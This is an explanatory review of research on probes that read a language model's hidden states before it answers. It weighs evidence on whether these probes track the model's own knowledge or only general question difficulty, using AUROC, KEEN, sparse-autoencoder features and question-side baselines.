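# Testing whether pre-generation correctness probes track a specific model's knowledge

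## What a pre-generation correctness probe is and what it might be reading

A pre-generation correctness probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a language model will answer a question correctly, using the model's internal state after it has processed the question but before it has produced any of its answer. Such probes often work well, but researchers disagree about why. A probe may be reading this particular model's knowledge, or only how hard the question is for any model.

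A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes a prompt's tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers), called the hidden state, for every token position. The model uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This produces an answer even if the model never stored the relevant fact, and wrong answers usually read as fluently as right ones. Researchers call these fluent wrong answers hallucinations or confabulations.

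If a probe predicts an error before the model answers, a system could decline, look the fact up, or pass the question to a stronger model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used probes this way to route problems among a pool of models. Predicting early may also make it easier to isolate the model's own state. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that a classifier with access to the finished answer may be checking that answer against the question, which is closer to reading comprehension.

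What the probe reads matters for both purposes. If it reads only how difficult a question is in general, a separate program without access to the model's internals could do the same job, and the probe's score might not change when the model learns or loses a fact.

### How researchers build a probe

Different groups build these probes in much the same way. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) describe a recent version of the method in full in *Masked by Consensus*. They start with questions that have known answers, such as those in TriviaQA, a large public collection of trivia. They put each question to the target model, the model whose correctness they want to predict, and use greedy decoding. This means the model always emits its most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. They then label each answer to a factual question y = 1 if it contains any accepted form of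 the true answer, ignoring capitalization, and y = 0 otherwise.

They also save the hidden state h at the last token of the question, when the model has processed the whole question but generated nothing. Chat models wrap a question in fixed markers, so which token counts as the last is partly a choice. Lugoloobi and colleagues try several of the closing marker positions and select among them by cross-validation. Researchers also choose which layers to save. Ashuach and colleagues save every fifth layer, while Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, saves all of them, which for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B means 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers per question. Kazei points out that reporting only the best layer can mislead, because the best of 29 correlated attempts will look slightly better than chance even when there is no signal.

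The pairs (h, y) then serve as training data for a logistic regression, which turns the hidden state into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts w and b until p tends to be high for questions the model answered correctly and low for the others. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to memorise its training questions, which is a real risk when h has thousands of entries. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) use an even simpler method in *No Answer Needed*. They set w to the difference between the average hidden state of the correctly answered questions and that of the wrongly answered ones. A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along that direction. Both methods are linear, meaning they only add up weighted entries of h. A linear probe can do very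 little computation of its own, so when it succeeds, the information was probably already in the hidden state in an accessible form.

Finally, the probe scores questions it was not trained on. Ashuach and colleagues split their data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and rotate until every part has been tested. The same steps work outside trivia. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies them to programming, where the label is whether the model's program passes its unit tests.

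The label y records whether the model's answer was right, which is not quite the same as whether the model knew it. A model can guess, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoid multiple-choice questions. A model can also refuse, and a two-way grade treats "I don't know" the same as a confident false answer, so Kazei grades answers as correct, wrong or refusal.

### AUROC

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of positive cases a classifier catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging moves. The area has a plainer meaning, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, set out for radiologists rating scans: it is the chance that a random diseased case gets a more suspicious rating than a random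 healthy one. For a correctness probe, it is the chance that a random correctly answered question scores above a random wrongly answered one. With n₁ correct and n₀ wrong answers,

AUROC = (1 / n₁n₀) × the sum of S over all correct–wrong pairs,

where S is 1 if the correctly answered question has the higher score, ½ if the two scores tie, and 0 if it has the lower score.

Suppose the target model answers three held-out questions correctly, and the probe scores them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The model answers two others wrongly, and the probe scores those 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of one correctly answered and one wrongly answered question, the probe scores the correctly answered question higher in five. The exception is the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs ordered properly, here 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ordering is 1.

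AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold and doesn't measure whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% success rate.

### P(IK), a trained estimate

In an older, closely related method, the model itself estimates, from the question alone, how likely it is to answer correctly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced this estimate as P(IK), short for the probability that "I know".

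To get it, they attached an extra output to the model, a "value head" that gives a single number. They sampled 30 answers to each question with some randomness and graded each one. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data held 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which pushes the head's output towards two-thirds. They both trained the head and read its score at the last token of the question.

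Unlike a linear probe, this procedure fine-tunes the whole model along with the head. A probe learns a few thousand weights and leaves the language model unchanged, so any information it uses was already in the model. P(IK) training can alter every weight in a model of up to 52 billion parameters, so a good estimate may partly reflect a skill that the training created. The training target is also correctness, which can differ from knowledge. In an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked integers at random.

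### Two hypotheses about what the probe reads

Kadavath and colleagues wanted P(IK) to capture whether the model knows the answer, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the model could instead be learning "how hard is this question in general?" This worry recurs throughout the later literature and also applies to linear probes. A probe's score could depend on whether this model has what it needs to answer (the knowledge hypothesis) or on features of the question that any competent reader could pick up (the difficulty hypothesis).

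The question "Which US state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" is hard for nearly every model. The answer is Idaho, and few texts mention this fact. Both hypotheses predict a low probe score on this question, so it can't be used to distinguish between them.

Some models can correctly name the winner of the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, Rod Steiger, and others can't. Kazei reports that Qwen3-1.7B confidently names the wrong actor, though the fact was probably in its training data. A model that retained more film history would get it right. The knowledge hypothesis predicts a high score for the model that stored the fact and a low one for Qwen. The difficulty hypothesis predicts similar scores for both, because the question's wording, topic and obscurity are the same for both.

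Seo and colleagues make this distinction by writing the hidden state s as a combination of two parts, s_Q and s_M. s_Q is question-side information, such as the topic, the format, or anything else about the question that different models could share. s_M is model-side information, such as whether this model has stored the fact or how confident it is. A probe that predicts correctness from s_M uses something like self-awareness, in their terms, while one that predicts it from s_Q uses only information about the question. Ashuach and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, calling the question-side part public and the model-side part private.

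Seo and colleagues cite the SelfAware dataset as a pure case of question-side information. It labels some questions as unanswerable, such as "What is a happy life?" The label doesn't depend on who is answering, so a classifier can predict it without any information about the answerer.

The notation separates s_M from the rest of the hidden state, but nobody can do this in practice. The hidden state in LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers, and nobody can identify which ones belong to s_M. The word "difficulty" also has more than one meaning. Lugoloobi and colleagues distinguish how hard a problem is for human students from how often a given model solves it, and train probes for each. Difficulty for a particular model already includes what that model knows, so the difficulty hypothesis refers instead to difficulty that models share. It also includes what the probe learns from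 the target model's own grades. If the target is strong in science and weak in history, the probe can learn to predict a lower chance of success on every history question. Its predictions then fit only that model, even though the probe used nothing from the hidden state except the topic.

### Why a high AUROC fits both

A probe that detected only whether the model had stored each fact would score well, since models mostly answer correctly when they have the fact. But a probe can also score well without any access to the model's knowledge.

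A scorer that knows nothing about the target model can still get a high AUROC if most questions are easy or hard for every model. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, every model answers 40 easy ones correctly and fails 40 hard ones. The other 20 depend on the model, and the target gets 10 of them right. The scorer gives 2 points to each easy question, 1 to each of the middle 20 and 0 to each hard one. The target has 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, which makes 2,500 pairs. The scorer orders 2,400 of them correctly and ties on the other 100. Each tie counts as half, so the scorer's AUROC is 2,450/2,500, or 0.98. On the 20 questions that depend on the target's own knowledge, its AUROC is 0.5.

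Real question sets are messier than this, but either hypothesis could easily explain published figures such as the 0.88 in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*.

A common precaution is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the question's text. Kazei uses four such baselines, built from features like the question's words, length and domain, and counts only the probe's margin over the best of them as the hidden state's contribution. This comparison catches crude shortcuts but does not show which hypothesis is right. A hidden state represents a question in much more detail than a word count does, so a probe may beat the baseline only because it has more information about the question. A tie is also ambiguous, because models tend to store facts that many texts repeat, so a classifier that detects obscure topics will partly track what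 the model knows from the question's text alone.

### Why one fixed model cannot settle the matter

Weak baselines are only part of the problem. The hidden state before generation is a function of the model's weights θ and the prompt x, so h = F(θ, x). Whether the model has stored the answer also depends on θ and x. When the weights are fixed, both depend only on the prompt. Each question then has one hidden state and one state of knowledge, so the data never contain the same question both with and without the answer stored. In principle, some property of the question could therefore account for anything the probe seems to detect about the model.

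Asking the same question many times does not help. With random sampling a model may answer correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, but every attempt starts from the same hidden state and gets the same score. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula. If λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, then

AUROC = λ × AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between problems).

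When a score is constant within each problem, every pair in the first term ties, so that term's AUROC is exactly ½. A pre-generation probe can therefore beat chance only on comparisons between different questions, which is where general difficulty has its effect.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) avoids this by reading the hidden state later, 48 tokens into the model's reasoning. By then, two attempts at the same question have diverged, and comparing them holds the question's difficulty fixed. This comparison isn't possible with a probe that reads the state before the first token, because the attempts haven't diverged yet.

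So something other than the question has to change. One approach is to train a probe to predict the target model's correctness from a different model's hidden states on the same questions. Another is to test probes on disagreement questions, which one of two models answers correctly and the other incorrectly. A third is to add knowledge to a model or remove it, then ask the model the same questions again.

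## The view that probes read what the particular model knows

Without a database to consult, a language model has to retrieve facts from its own weights, and part of that retrieval happens while it processes the question. Supporters of the knowledge hypothesis argue that the hidden state at the end of the question should therefore differ depending on whether the retrieval worked, and that a probe could detect the difference. They point to probes that keep working on new kinds of question, and to experiments that found a signal inside the model marking which names it recognises.

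### A probe that transfers from trivia to other facts

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference-of-means direction on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other sets of questions. Three cover facts: which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won gold in an Olympic event. The fourth is simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?"), and the fifth is GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

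They also trained a predictor for comparison that doesn't use the target model's hidden states. A separate OpenAI embedding model converts each question into a vector of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. A logistic regression trained on TriviaQA then predicts the target model's correctness from that vector. The table gives the range of AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Question-text classifier |
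|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier did better than the direction for five of the six models. The direction did better for every model on cities, birth years and simple arithmetic, and for all but Qwen 2.5 7B on medals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text classifier had learned accidental regularities in the trivia questions, while the hidden state contains "a genuine, transferable signal of self-competence". The direction worked well with only 160 training questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the results from the full set of 48,540. That suggests the signal is prominent in the hidden state rather than a combination of many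 weak cues.

GSM8K is the exception, with scores close to chance. Switching from the layer that worked best for TriviaQA to the one that worked best for GSM8K only raised the AUROC to between 0.55 and 0.68. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and reasoning through arithmetic rely on different internal mechanisms. The low scores fit the knowledge view reasonably well, because success on a word problem depends mostly on steps the model has yet to carry out, and less on stored facts. The good results on simple sums fit less well, because larger numbers presumably make a sum harder for any model, so a probe could do well there using question-side information.

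Some of the models answered "I don't know" even when the prompt asked for a specific answer. The grading counted these replies as wrong, so the probe was not trained to tell them apart from false answers. They still clustered at the low end of the direction, below the questions where the model tried to answer and failed. The direction is therefore related to the model's own tendency to abstain, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say it could also be read as confidence. For Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. These high scores could reflect either the model's confidence or how famous the people are.

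### KEEN, a probe that reads only a name

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) describes a probe called KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities). Given only the name of a person, place or thing, and no question, KEEN estimates what share of common questions about it the model would answer correctly.

They insert each name s into the prompt "This document describes [s]" and save the hidden state at the name's last token. They do this at three consecutive layers centred three-quarters of the way through the model, which in a 40-layer model means layers 29, 30 and 31. They rescale each entry of these vectors to run from 0 to 1 across the set of entities, then average the three vectors into a single vector z. The score is

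score(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·z))

where θ holds one learned weight for each number in z. This is the same S-shaped (sigmoid) function that logistic regression uses, but here the label is a fraction, not a yes or no. Pythia 12B, an open model, answered about two-thirds of 12 questions on George Washington correctly, so Washington's label for that model is 0.67. Training adjusts θ to minimise the squared difference between scores and labels.

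The labels came from 3,472 entities, with about five questions each, and the test used entities that were absent from training. Across six models, KEEN's scores had a linear correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the model's actual accuracy, compared with at most 0.32 for the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. A KEEN probe trained on question answering also predicted the accuracy of biographies the model wrote, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.62. KEEN scores were also lower for entities on which the model more often declined to answer.

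KEEN uses the same prompt for every entity, with no question in it, so the probe can't use a question's wording, length or format as a shortcut. The probe has only the entity's name and whatever the model's weights add to it.

The comparison with popularity is weaker than it looks, because a few entities get far more page views than the rest and a linear correlation handles such uneven data badly. Gottesman and Geva report in a footnote that they also tried the logarithm of page views. KEEN still did better, but only slightly for the biographies written by the model Vicuna 13B, where the correlation was 0.66 for KEEN, 0.65 for log page views and 0.37 for raw page views.

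Another version of KEEN shows which tokens the probe relies on. Gottesman and Geva converted the hidden states into scores for every token in the model's vocabulary, then kept only the 50 tokens that mattered most. This smaller probe's predictions still correlated with accuracy at 0.48 to 0.64. Tokens that raised the predicted accuracy included "Senator", "Players" and "Movie", while many that lowered it were abbreviations and word fragments. Gottesman and Geva interpret the two groups as clusters of knowledge and "holes" in it. But the positive tokens are also topic labels, so the probe may have learned only which topics the model does well on.

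KEEN can't settle this, because it gives one score per entity. It might estimate that a model will be 55% accurate about Napoleon, but not whether the model knows which military academy he attended. Gottesman and Geva also tried a more direct test, which was to check whether the score changes when a model gains or loses facts about the same entity.

### Where the signal could come from

KEEN relies on an account of factual recall by Geva, Bastings and colleagues, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", and found three steps. First, the early layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", then moves to the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention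 heads, the components that move information between positions, extract the matching attribute, here Apple, from the subject's hidden state.

To test this, they blocked attention from the last position to particular words, a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They also converted the hidden state at the end of the name into a ranking of tokens, took the top 50, and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

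This gives the knowledge view a plausible mechanism. If the model has stored a lot about a name, the early layers will produce a hidden state with many more attributes than if it has stored little, and a linear probe could measure the difference. But Geva and colleagues examined only prompts that the models completed correctly, so they did not show what happens with unfamiliar names.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. These directions, called features or latents, often correspond to recognisable concepts. Ferrando and colleagues asked the open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two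 attributes right and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

For each feature, they calculated the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown entities that did, and looked for features that separated the two groups in all four categories. They found some features that were active almost only on known entities and others that were active almost only on unknown ones. The "unknown" feature responds to "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the "known" feature responds to the real titles, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". These features were clearest in the middle layers, and Llama 3.1 8B had similar ones.

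Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these features. They added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the hidden state at the end of the name and at the chat markers after the question:

h_new = h + αd

Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, when it had previously refused only some. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals and could lead the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Editing the weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction sharply reduced refusals. Ten random features, added at the same strength, served as a control. The added vector was large, about twice as long as the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the two bigger models.

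They also found that the "unknown" direction makes later attention heads, including those that extract attributes, attend less to the name. This connects recognition to the recall process that Geva and colleagues described. The signal affects whether the model attempts retrieval and whether it refuses, so it is more than a by-product that a probe can detect.

Other work links recognition to a particular model's training data. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, used the Pythia models because all their training text, the Pile, is public and searchable. The typical real name in their test appeared in the Pile between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the typical invented name at most twice. A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the name distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more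 than 2 billion parameters. The models still usually gave specific completions for invented names, even when a vaguer one would have been true.

### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Recognising an entity is different from knowing a particular fact about it. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) measured both in four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The test names were famous, real but obscure, or invented, with 42 of each kind in every category. A linear probe separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. Simple measures of the concentration of the model's internal activity also separated famous names from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.96, so the signal did not depend on the invented names looking odd.

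The recognition signal was almost the same in models that differed greatly in how much they could say correctly. When asked who each of 42 famous athletes was, the smallest model gave no fully correct answers, and the larger ones gave 2, 10 and 19. This grading was strict and penalised some answers only because they were cut off, but under more lenient grading the count still rose from 6 to 33 across the models. Predicting which answers about the famous athletes would be right was much harder. The best result, 0.93 for the largest model, did not hold consistently across models and grading standards.

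Ferrando and colleagues saw a similar gap. Excluding refusals, they searched for features that predict errors just before the answer starts, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. That feature is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is under investigation. This is some evidence of an uncertainty signal beyond name recognition, but a much weaker one.

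### Does the evidence establish the knowledge view?

The results rule out some question-side explanations. A probe that relied on the phrasing of trivia questions wouldn't work on birth years, and one that relied on question length would have nothing to use in KEEN's prompt. Raw page views can't account for KEEN's correlations.

A richer measure of difficulty could still explain nearly all of these results. Suppose the hidden states of any good language model include an estimate of how much text exists about a name. A probe trained on trivia would learn to use that estimate, because people write more about the answers to easy questions. The same probe would score Einstein's birth year above an obscure wrestler's and Paris above Hungerford, so it would transfer to people and cities. It would also beat page views, which measure what people read about on Wikipedia rather than what models train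 on. It would predict correctness poorly on GSM8K, where the names are incidental.

The comparison with question text doesn't rule this out either, because the embedding may capture a question's obscurity less well than any language model's hidden state does. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues replaced the embedding approach's logistic regression with a more flexible classifier based on decision trees, it beat the direction for all six models on TriviaQA, the dataset it was trained on, scoring 0.83 to 0.90. Part of that lead may come from the classifier, since the direction is computed by difference-of-means, a deliberately crude method.

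Kazei found little extra information about correctness in the hidden states of small models. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, which could use the question's category as a rough guide to difficulty. On obscure questions, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate. Both differences are within the variation between test splits.

Lugoloobi and colleagues argue more directly that the signal is specific to the model. They used about 4,000 maths competition problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the student scores did. The two kinds of difficulty also diverged as the model reasoned for longer. The researchers conclude that models encode their own kind of difficulty, distinct from human difficulty. But a comparison with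 students can't show that the signal is specific to one model, because the same differences could appear if the probe tracked what is hard for language models in general. In the same experiments, probes predicted human difficulty much more accurately (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64).

The recognition features are the best evidence for the knowledge view, because a model can only recognise a name that its training included. But most large models train on much of the same public text, so they will recognise mostly the same names, and a probe could read that signal from any of them. The signal would be specific to the target model only for names and facts that it learned and other models did not.

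## The view that probes read how hard the question is

Critics of the knowledge hypothesis accept that probes predict correctness, but argue that someone could make most of the same predictions without knowing anything about the particular model, because question sets often contain clues about which questions most models get right. A probe trained on right and wrong answers will pick up these clues whether or not the researchers intend it.

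### Clues in the question sets

Seo and colleagues found several of these clues, which they call question-side shortcuts, in the question sets that earlier studies had used to predict hallucinations.

Some questions seem hard because their answer keys are incomplete. The dataset SimpleQuestions, for example, asks "What is a TV action show?" and lists a single answer, *Genji Tsushin Agedama*. ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, but a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If many questions about people's fields have this flaw, a probe can learn to give all of them low scores. It will then seem to detect missing knowledge when it has only detected a type of question with a bad answer key.

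Probes can also use a question's topic. In ParaRel, LLaMA-3-8B answers nearly everything correctly on some topics and almost nothing on others, so a probe that detects the topic can often predict the result. Seo and colleagues note that a probe that has learned to associate history with wrong answers would give a question about Abraham Lincoln a low score, even if the model could answer it.

The format of a question matters too, because a model that guesses on a yes/no question will be right about half the time. On Mintaka, a trivia dataset, LLaMA-3-8B answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly but only 40% of those with a numerical answer. Models also tend to fail on questions whose answers change over time, such as "How old is Barack Obama?"

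Researchers can remove the clues they notice, for example by dropping yes/no questions. Seo and colleagues doubted that anyone could find every clue by hand, so they tried to measure the clues' total effect.

### The Approximate Question-side Effect

The method uses a second predictor that can represent what a question is about but has stored very few facts. This predictor is sBERT, a sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning. It has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than LLaMA-3-8B.

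The derivation starts from the split of the hidden state into question-side information s_Q and model-side information s_M. Let A be the performance of a classifier, such as its AUROC, given some information. Seo and colleagues want A(s_M), but nobody can extract s_M and test it separately. They assume that the two contributions add up:

A(s_Q, s_M) ≈ A(s_Q) + A(s_M)

and therefore

A(s_M) ≈ A(s_Q, s_M) − A(s_Q).

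The first term on the right is the performance of a self-probe, which has access to the whole hidden state. Seo and colleagues estimate the second by training another classifier to predict LLaMA's correctness from sBERT's vector for the same question. This also assumes that sBERT captures roughly the same question-side information as LLaMA, and that the few facts sBERT has stored are unrelated to the ones LLaMA has stored. If both assumptions hold, the sBERT classifier can use only question-side information. Its score is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), and they attribute the amount by which the self-probe outperforms it to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. Both classifiers are small three-layer neural networks rather than linear probes.

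Across six question sets, the encoder predicted LLaMA-3-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83. The highest score was on ParaRel, which Seo and colleagues tested both with questions on the same topics as the training questions and with questions only on topics absent from training.

| ParaRel test questions | Encoder (AQE) | Self-probe | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topics as in training | 0.8261 | 0.8876 | 0.0615 |
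| New topics | 0.5755 | 0.7034 | 0.1279 |

An encoder with no access to LLaMA's hidden states scored 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the self-probe. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the encoder reached 84% of the self-probe's performance. The self-probe's score is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that LLaMA's hidden state contains information about what LLaMA knows.

On new topics, the encoder fell most of the way to chance and the self-probe lost nearly half of its above-chance performance. This supports the critics, since much of what the self-probe had learned was specific to the training topics. But the self-probe still scored 0.70 on topics where the encoder was nearly useless, which the crudest version of the difficulty view can't explain. With the larger LLaMA-3-70B, the encoder similarly fell from 0.86 on familiar topics to 0.53 on new ones, while the self-probe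 fell from 0.90 to 0.69.

### Problems with the subtraction

The excess is hard to interpret as an amount of self-knowledge, because LLaMA's excess doubled on new topics even though its weights were the same in both tests. Seo and colleagues suggest that a probe relies more on model-side information when question-side clues are scarce. A simpler explanation is that AUROC cannot exceed 1. The encoder scored 0.83 on familiar topics, which left the self-probe at most 0.17 to gain, and 0.58 on new topics, which left 0.42. The self-probe achieved 35% of the possible gain on familiar topics and 30% on new ones, so by this measure its advantage hardly changed.

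The assumption that the two effects add up is also doubtful. It can't hold for AUROC, because useless information scores 0.5 rather than 0. It also fails when the two kinds of information overlap. Suppose a model has stored 80 of 100 facts on one topic and 20 of 100 on another, and answers correctly exactly when it has the fact. A probe that detects only whether the fact is stored would have an AUROC of 1, and a classifier that detects only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.80. Subtraction would attribute 0.80 to the question and 0.20 to the model, which greatly understates the model-side signal, since the probe made no use of the topic.

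A weak encoder causes the opposite error. sBERT probably separates history questions from physics questions, but it may not capture that one historical figure is much more obscure than another. If LLaMA's hidden state represents obscurity better, the subtraction wrongly includes that advantage in the estimate of self-knowledge.

Ashuach and colleagues used a much stronger encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is about as large as their target models. Self-probes did only slightly better than this encoder on three factual question sets, and no better on two sets of maths problems. The margin by which self-probes beat sBERT is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the model-side signal, and the hidden states of other large language models are a more demanding baseline.

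### Length, wording and other simple predictors

Researchers were already using programs called assessors to predict models' success from question text alone. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for such programs, includes baseline assessors for 41 language models. These baselines use vectors representing the question's meaning or counts of short word sequences, not the model's internal state.

A probe's apparent advantage depends heavily on which features of the question the baseline includes. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* controls for one feature, prompt length. On 444 programming tasks, length alone predicted with an AUROC of 0.657 whether the model's code would pass its tests. To remove its influence, the author fitted a separate straight line to predict each of the hidden state's 2,560 entries from prompt length, then subtracted the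 predicted values. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.881 to 0.842.

Length is a poor measure of difficulty, though. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, which grades them as easy, medium or hard, and the study didn't control for those grades. A task's wording may be a much better guide to its difficulty than its length. On LiveCodeBench tasks, Lugoloobi and colleagues got AUROCs of up to 0.86 from a classifier that used only word frequencies in the prompt, compared with up to 0.91 from linear probes. When the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered maths problems with greedy decoding, even the number of words predicted its success better than a linear probe did (0.73 against 0.68).

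A better measure of difficulty can remove most of a probe's advantage. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests this on 1,164 logic puzzles, with a probe that reads the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. Adding the hidden states to a baseline built from the model's token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153. When the baseline also included six facts about each puzzle, such as the number of rules and proof steps, the gain fell to 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. One of the six facts was which option was correct, so this baseline couldn't be used on new questions, but it is a fair test of what the probe adds.

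The same experiment also found a signal that difficulty can't explain. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct attempt higher 74% of the time. But that signal came from the early reasoning. At the end of the prompt, where a pre-generation probe reads, the hidden state predicted little beyond the puzzle's difficulty.

Bulut predicted the correctness of 192,315 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 without using the questions or the answers themselves. The predictor used only the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were correct, and most problems had only one other attempt. Its AUROC was still 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that studies of probes on reasoning models have reported.

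Bulut then rebuilt one of those published probes, which reads hidden states four tokens into the answer. It scored 0.849 when comparing attempts at different problems, but 0.496, about chance, when comparing attempts at the same problem. The probe detected something about the problem but almost nothing about how the attempt was going.

This is strong evidence against one interpretation of probe scores, but it doesn't show whether probes track the model's knowledge or the question's difficulty. Bulut's predictor used the same model's other attempts, and a low success rate on those could mean that the problem is hard for every model or that this model lacks something others have. The signal should also be the same for every attempt at a question under the knowledge hypothesis, because the model's stored facts don't change between attempts.

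Newer results from Kazei are harder to explain with the difficulty view. Kazei compared probes with four text-based baselines on PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. The probe was more accurate than the best baseline by 4.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Model size doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its margin was only 5.8 points. On TriviaQA, Llama's margin was again more than twice that of Qwen3-1.7B. Llama's probes kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common result when Kazei applied them to other question sets without retraining.

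If probes detect only general difficulty, it is odd that two small models differ so much on the same questions. Llama may represent obscurity more clearly, and Kazei's baselines are too simple to rule that out. But Kazei also points to a difference in training. Meta trained Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. That training depended on the model's own mistakes, so it could have strengthened a model-specific signal. The signal isn't just an upcoming refusal, since about 83% of the margin remained when Kazei excluded refusals from the evaluation.

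### Human difficulty and the model's own success

Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments on maths competition problems are some of the best evidence that hidden states represent difficulty in a general sense. Their measure of human difficulty comes from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is from large numbers of students' answers. They measured each model's own success rate by having it attempt every problem repeatedly and recording the share of correct answers. They then trained separate linear probes to predict the two measures from the hidden state before generation.

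The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the probes' predictions and the true values. It is 1 when the predictions put the problems in exactly the right order and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Users can choose how much reasoning GPT-OSS-20B does before answering.

| Model | Human difficulty | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
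| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 |

In every row, the probes predicted how hard a question was for humans better than they predicted whether the model would succeed. The gap grew with more reasoning, almost entirely because the probes got worse at predicting the model's success. A critic would say this is expected if hidden states mostly encode information about the problem.

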